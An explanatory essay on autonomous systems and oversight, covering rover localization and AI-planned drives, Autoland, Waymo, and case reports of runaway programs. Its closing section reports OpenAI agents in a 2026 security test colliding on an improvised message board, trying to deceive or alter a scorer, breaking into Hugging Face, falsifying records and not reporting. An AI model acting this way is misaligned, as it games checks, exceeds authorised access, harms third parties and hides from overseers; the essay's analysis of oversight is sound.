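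Since February 2026, the rover has been able to do the comparison itself. A new program called Mars Global Localization matches a panorama from the rover's cameras to an orbital map stored on board. It takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. In tests on pictures from 264 earlier stops, it found the right place every time.

The program runs on a commercial processor, of a type once common in smartphones, that the rover had used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Some of the processor's memory cells have become unreliable, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February, after a drive of 159 metres, the first attempt failed because of a memory problem. The next two gave identical answers, and the rover updated its position. When the rover used the program again on 16 February,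 it needed only two attempts.

JPL says the rover could now drive a potentially unlimited distance without contacting Earth. But the program works only inside the orbital map that people have uploaded, which covered about one square kilometre in February. The program makes the rover more independent by removing a common reason for waiting, but engineers still choose the destination and the mapped area.

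### Waypoints from a language model

In December 2025 Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, did part of the human planners' work by choosing the waypoints for two of the Perseverance rover's drives. JPL gave it the orbital pictures and slope data that planners normally use. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

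Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model planned the route. Engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

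Engineers also reviewed the route and made small changes. In one place, pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than the model had. JPL's announcement describes a route made without the input of human route planners, which is true of the model's draft but not quite of the route the rover drove.

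The general model proposed a plan on Earth, a job that had needed human judgement about a whole landscape, and people decided whether to send the plan to the rover. That makes the model a tool in Karnofsky's sense, although the same model can act as an agent in other products. On Mars, the rover's narrow planner still selected the path between waypoints and guided the six wheels safely over the next few metres. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the options the planner evaluated.

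Two good drives are weak evidence of reliability, because a planner whose routes failed half the time would still get both right one time in four. Neither organisation compares the model's routes with human planners' routes over the same ground. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers estimate it will halve planning time.

### The distance record

The Mars rover Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026, when its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres. According to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026), Opportunity drove 45.16 kilometres in almost 15 years, and Perseverance passed that distance in five and a half. NASA (2026) calls Perseverance's total the farthest any vehicle has driven on another world.

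The breakdown by mode from Maimone and colleagues gives 42.3 kilometres for 11 December 2025, while IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives 39.96 for the same date. The larger figure is the distance that the engineers commanded, evidently not the odometer reading. A rover covers less ground than commanded when its wheels slip.

The record owes a lot to the software, but also to people's choices. Maimone and colleagues credit the rover's pace partly to its computers and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. Their team has included up to 60 engineers. For the longest drive in one sol, 411.7 metres in June 2025, the team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm and used the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of its cameras for as long as possible. Glare still forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading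 towards the Sun.

The total distance is also a poor measure of how long the rover can go without instructions. In early 2022 it drove 509.75 metres over three sols on a single plan from Earth, which NASA described as the longest such distance for any Mars rover at the time. A record of 45 kilometres therefore consists of many short trips, each with a new plan. People check the rover's position and condition between trips, so, as with a satnav, a mistake on one trip has little chance of carrying over to the next.

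### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, has a much shorter record. It flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot can't. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a 1999 crash. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, and its two pilots did not respond to air traffic controllers for nearly four hours. All six people on board died when it crashed in South Dakota.

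A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start on its own, for instance when an automatic descent triggered by low cabin pressure has gone on for some time. Autoland keeps the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport. Garmin's engineers decided in advance which factors count in that choice, including runway size, wind and rain. The program then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can take back control by cancelling it.

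Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the automatic descent and then Autoland engaged without anyone pressing a button. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, broadcast the aircraft's position by radio, announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed safely.

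Both pilots were conscious. According to Buffalo River Aviation, the company that managed the aircraft, they had put on their oxygen masks at once and left Autoland on because the situation was complex and unpredictable. Autoland had responded to the cabin pressure, and its designers had assumed it would fly only when the crew could not. The radio message reflected that assumption. The program apparently had no way to represent an emergency in which the pilots were awake and watching.

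The same assumption limited what the pilots could do. Another pilot nearby recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Autoland also cannot abort a landing and try again. The flight manual's description of the system doesn't mention this, so a pilot supervising it might not know when to step in.

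Garmin's assumption about the crew also helped the system win approval. Regulators require equipment on airliners to cause no more than about one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Garmin argued that an emergency system could be less reliable because an aircraft with no working pilot is very likely to crash anyway. American and European regulators generally agreed.

That reasoning depends on how well someone on board could land the plane. Suppose, with invented figures, that Autoland fails in one landing in 1,000. If the pilot has collapsed and no passenger can fly, it raises the chance of survival from almost zero to 99.9%. But it makes landing 100 times as dangerous for a healthy crew who would crash only once in 100,000 landings. The King Air's pilots were between these cases because they were conscious but had just lost cabin pressure, and nobody can tell from one flight whether they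 chose the safer option.

The detailed account of the flight comes mainly from Buffalo River Aviation, and no official findings support it. In a statement carried by AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, confirmed the landing and said it was investigating. But it described a pilot who "lost communication with air traffic control" and did not mention a decision to leave Autoland on. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. People can manage without a pressurised cabin at that altitude, which fits the company's description of the fault.

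### A robotaxi fleet in a power cut

On the same Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and many of the city's traffic lights. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's program drives the car and picks the route to the passenger's destination. The company decides where the cars operate and how they should handle situations such as a dark traffic light. When a car encounters something unclear, such as a lane that may be closed, the program can send a question to remote staff. They can answer it or suggest a path, but they don't drive the car, and the program can use or reject their advice.

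Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that a light was out, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

A few staff can support a large fleet as long as the cars have trouble at different times. Suppose the staff can answer 100 questions a minute and 150 arrive. The queue grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes a car that sends a new question waits five minutes in the junction for an answer. A power cut gives every car the same problem at once. Years of ordinary driving would not reveal this weakness, because each car had handled unlit traffic lights well enough on its own. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks.

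### School buses and crash rates

Waymo's cars also broke a rule that they should have followed without help. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing such a bus, including some after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a formal recall of the software on just over 3,000 cars, which received the correction as another software update.

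Faults and repairs both spread quickly among vehicles that share a program. The police can fine a human driver who illegally passes a school bus, and other drivers are no more likely to do the same. But every robotaxi with the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation. A successful correction would also reach all of them, though the first attempt in Austin evidently missed some cases.

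The violations in Austin caused no reported injuries, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes such as Waymo's best-known safety study. Kusano and colleagues at the company published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, and adjusted the human figures for crashes that nobody reports to the police. They also accounted for robotaxis driving more in some parts of a city than in others.

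In a study of its own cars, Waymo found that they had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These reductions are too large to be explained by small errors in the human figures. A company's study of its own product may be biased, but American companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data.

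The comparison is between human drivers and Waymo's whole service, including its remote staff, its maintenance crews and its choice of where and when to operate. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or in badly maintained cars. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it doesn't measure how the program would perform without the staff, or in a snowstorm in a city Waymo has never mapped.

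The study is also too small to show how often the cars kill people. In the United States, roughly one person dies on the road for every 80 million miles driven. A fleet with that same death rate would have about a 49% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would prove little. The chance would fall to 5% at about 240 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since the study, but each major change to the software or the service area makes the earlier miles a less reliable guide to future safety.

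## Case reports of programs that ran out of hand

People can often trace the causes of a single incident in which a program got out of hand, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it, as they can calculate Waymo's crash rate from millions of miles of driving. They have traced what went wrong in a Xerox experiment around 1980, the Morris worm of 1988, a stock-trading program at Knight Capital in 2012, and a group of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. This section describes what each program's goal was, what went wrong, how long people took to notice and stop it, and whether the program used any means outside its design.

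### A worm that crashed every machine it reached

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 computers on one network, and many of them were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described a way to use them. Their worm was a single computation spread over several machines, each of which held a copy of the program, called a segment. The worm's basic goal was to keep a set number of segments running.

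To add a machine, a segment queried the computers on the network one at a time until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments then sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting for too long, the others treated it as failed and looked for a replacement. A worm could not take over a machine that was in use, because the machine had to accept the request to restart. The worms also had no code for writing to disk, so they could not damage a disk that a user had left in the drive.

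One worm showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another telephoned people at times they had chosen, and a third tested the connections between up to 120 machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test its control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and the machine crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly, but they never confirmed this.

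A fault like that would explain how a small worm did so much damage. Suppose a worm needs three segments and has two. It loads a faulty copy onto a third machine, which crashes and sends no status report. The worm still has two segments, so it tries a fourth machine, and then a fifth. It could crash every idle machine in the building this way and still have only two segments.

Nobody could tell which machines still held working segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. But the researchers had vaguely worried about such an accident and had built in a stop signal. They broadcast it from a separate program, and every segment stopped. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

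A worm could also grow without a faulty copy. If somebody disconnected the middle of the network cable, a worm with one segment at each end would become two worms, because each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement on another machine. Once the cable was reconnected, four machines would be running a worm meant for two. The researchers therefore wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. Later worms ran for weeks, and one for over a month, until people stopped them.

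The simplest of these programs, the "existential worm", did nothing except keep itself running. The researchers used it to test the control mechanism, so it was probably the one that failed that night. Staying on was the worm's only purpose, not a means to winning games as it would be for Omohundro's chess robot, yet the worm stopped at once when it received the stop signal. It had a procedure for replacing lost machines, but no model of the people who could stop it and no planner that could look for a way around them.

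### One copy in seven

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into computers on the internet and copied itself onto them. It reached thousands of machines and disrupted work and connections for many days, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*. Radware's *Morris Worm* reports that his stated purpose was to gauge the size of the network. He meant the program to stay unnoticed, and it did not destroy files.

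A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, and its opinion explains how his worm got out of hand. Before copying itself to another computer, the worm checked whether that computer already had a copy. Morris realised that administrators could block the worm by making their machines falsely signal that they did, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He expected any extra copies to disappear when people restarted their machines, typically every week or two, but he underestimated how often the worm would check each machine.

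Some invented figures show how sensitive the result is to this choice. Suppose each copy contacts seven already infected machines an hour. On average, one of them gets another copy, so the number of copies doubles every hour. A machine with one copy would have about 1,000 after ten hours, if it could keep running that long. If the worm ignored the answer one time in 700 instead, the number would grow by 1% an hour. The same machine would have about five copies after a week, and the next restart would clear them.

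Administrators noticed the worm within hours because it slowed their machines badly. Morris had not built in a stop signal. That night he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. At PARC, by contrast, the stop signal could still get through, and every segment was already programmed to shut down when it received it.

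How far the worm spread is uncertain. The usual figure is 10% of the network, or about 6,000 of 60,000 machines. Radware and eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) both give the percentage. In 1989 the US General Accounting Office traced the 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which somebody had then applied to the whole internet. The worm ran on only two makes of computer, and their share of the machines at other sites differed from MIT's. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer. This evidence supports an estimate about as precise as Spafford's "thousands".

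The Morris worm was not authorized to enter any of the machines it infected, but it entered them only by methods that Robert Morris had written into it. When all of these methods failed on a machine, the worm could only try again later.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, had a routing program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, the program might send orders for 100 at a time, count the shares it had bought, and stop at 1,000.

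On 1 August 2012, a trading program handling 212 small customer orders failed to stop and sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that these led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, or about 19,000 for each customer order.

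The cause went back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the feature that counted filled shares to another part of the program. Nobody retested the old function to see whether it would still stop, as Feldman also notes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case.

In late July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth ran the old function, which sent child orders without counting the shares it had already bought or sold.

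Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30, with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The firm also had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the old function was still on those servers and began to run there too.

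Knight was left with unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion, counting the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million per minute of the fault. The internal account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in about one second. A program like PARC's worm watcher could have stopped the trading at that point, before a person could have read an email.

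In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### A bounded test with impossible tasks

Unlike these earlier programs, OpenAI's agents were general-purpose. In July 2026, the company was testing how well they could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a specified software flaw, and no other, to retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability.

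The goal was about as limited as a satnav's, but some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that no model has ever solved any of 198 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. A satnav reports that there is no route when every road is closed, but these agents kept looking for solutions because they had large budgets of computing time and had been through training that favoured persistence.

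Three outside researchers studied what happened next, using about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all used one internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and posted one asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned tasks to others, set rules for vetoing risky plans, and passed on their notes when their time ran low.

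Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct string for any task without using the flaw. A research paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their records and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive or alter this scorer instead of simply submitting the string.

OpenAI had not installed any such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated strings. The agents' search therefore started from a false assumption about the test, much as a satnav may plan a route using a map that shows an open road as closed.

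The agents extended their search to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected its private data to contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They gained control of some production systems and copied private data and code, but found no way to defeat the imagined scorer.

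### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things for two months. In May, agents in training left notes for one another in the same package service. On about 26 May, an OpenAI team saw one of them do this and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not have to stop the run.

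On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service, erased the messages and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet realized that the agents were communicating. The new message board appeared a day later.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI stopped the tests after a further alert on 19 July. It did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, 12 days after the message board appeared and 23 days after staff had let the earlier run continue. At Knight, too, people had received automatic messages without understanding them.

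The attack had already lost most of its momentum by then. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs, but they do not know which one. Human oversight may therefore have had little to do with the timing.

A search of the records found three to six agents that considered telling a person about the cheating or hacking, but none that did. One agent wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

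### Whether each program went beyond its design

| Program | Goal | What went wrong | Time until people stopped it | Means outside its design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC worm | Keep a set number of segments running | Machines crashed when they loaded it, so it kept trying others | One night | None |
| Morris worm | Spread unnoticed across the internet | Copies built up until machines slowed or failed | Days | None |
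| Knight's router | Fill customers' orders | An old function no longer counted filled shares | 45 minutes | None |
| OpenAI's agents | Retrieve a string by using one named flaw | Some tasks were impossible, and agents tried to defeat the scorer | 12 days from the first message on the board | A message board, other companies' computers, and altered records |

The worms only copied themselves to other machines and Knight's router only placed orders, as people had programmed them to do. They caused harm by repeating these actions too many times. OpenAI's agents used methods that nobody had listed, like the imagined agent that could hire a boat when a flood closed the roads. They used a package service to pass messages and broke into a company that had no part in the test.

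If a corrupted copy caused the failure at PARC, the program that crashed the machines was not quite the original. Knight's old function had also lost the feature that made it stop. Neither program worked as its makers intended, but they took no new kinds of action.

For OpenAI's agents, the answer depends on whether "design" means the instructions or the training. The instructions were clear, and the agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it counted as manipulation. More often, agents recognized the objection but carried on.

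OpenAI found that during training it had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unauthorised means. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels. Nobody had listed the message board as an action, but rewards had strengthened the habits that led to it. The CoinRun networks learned to "go right" in a similar way, from a reward that their makers had meant for something else.

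### What the agents were after

The two main reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had also reported in July. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30.

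These figures favour the scorer, but they are uncertain. The same private file could have served both purposes, and the investigators say the two motives were often hard to separate. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors in the analysis and was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though all the examples found were small tests.

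It is also unclear whether each agent was still pursuing its assigned goal. Many did work that could help only other agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while gathering information for the rest. One reasoned that the sacrifice made sense because its own chance of success was close to zero. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others. The agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, or carried over habits from training in teamwork. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

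This behaviour only partly fits Omohundro's predictions. The agents gathered credentials and control over computers, which were useful for many purposes, and 66 of the 100 agents examined showed a general interest in such access. But the volunteers gave up their own runs, whereas the planner in the halted-trip calculation took a detour to avoid being halted.

OpenAI also set the period that the outside researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The researchers state that the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of computing credit for the analysis. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that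 investigates air crashes.

### From one incident to a rate

A case report can show that something is possible. Since July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to doubt that hundreds of agents could organise an attack that nobody had asked for. A report can also identify causes that people can remove. The old function would not have run that morning if Knight's technician had updated the eighth server, and OpenAI's agents could not have met on that message board if the company had kept them on separate package services.

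Case reports are a poor guide to how often programs run out of hand, because people write reports about failures. Knight's router had worked on other days, most of which left no public record. Chance also affects which failures become known. Shoch and Hupp chose to describe an embarrassing night, Knight's losses were too large to hide, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

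The OpenAI case does not give a reliable rate, because the agents did not act independently. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that the company launched used the message board. That would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 2% of 60,000, and OpenAI has not published the exact number. Of 533 agents that were on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it, over 90% soon joined in. If the first few messages had gone unanswered, the number might have been close to zero. For estimating how often agents start such an attack, the 700 participants are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

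A better estimate requires running the same tasks many times and changing one condition. OpenAI did this after the incident, measuring how often a model broke into computers outside its task during ExploitGym. It first gave the model the basic instructions that the company uses for research models, then the instructions and software that its customers get. In preliminary results, the rate was more than 100 times lower in the second setup. The company ran this test on its own models and does not give the starting rate, so the remaining risk is unknown.
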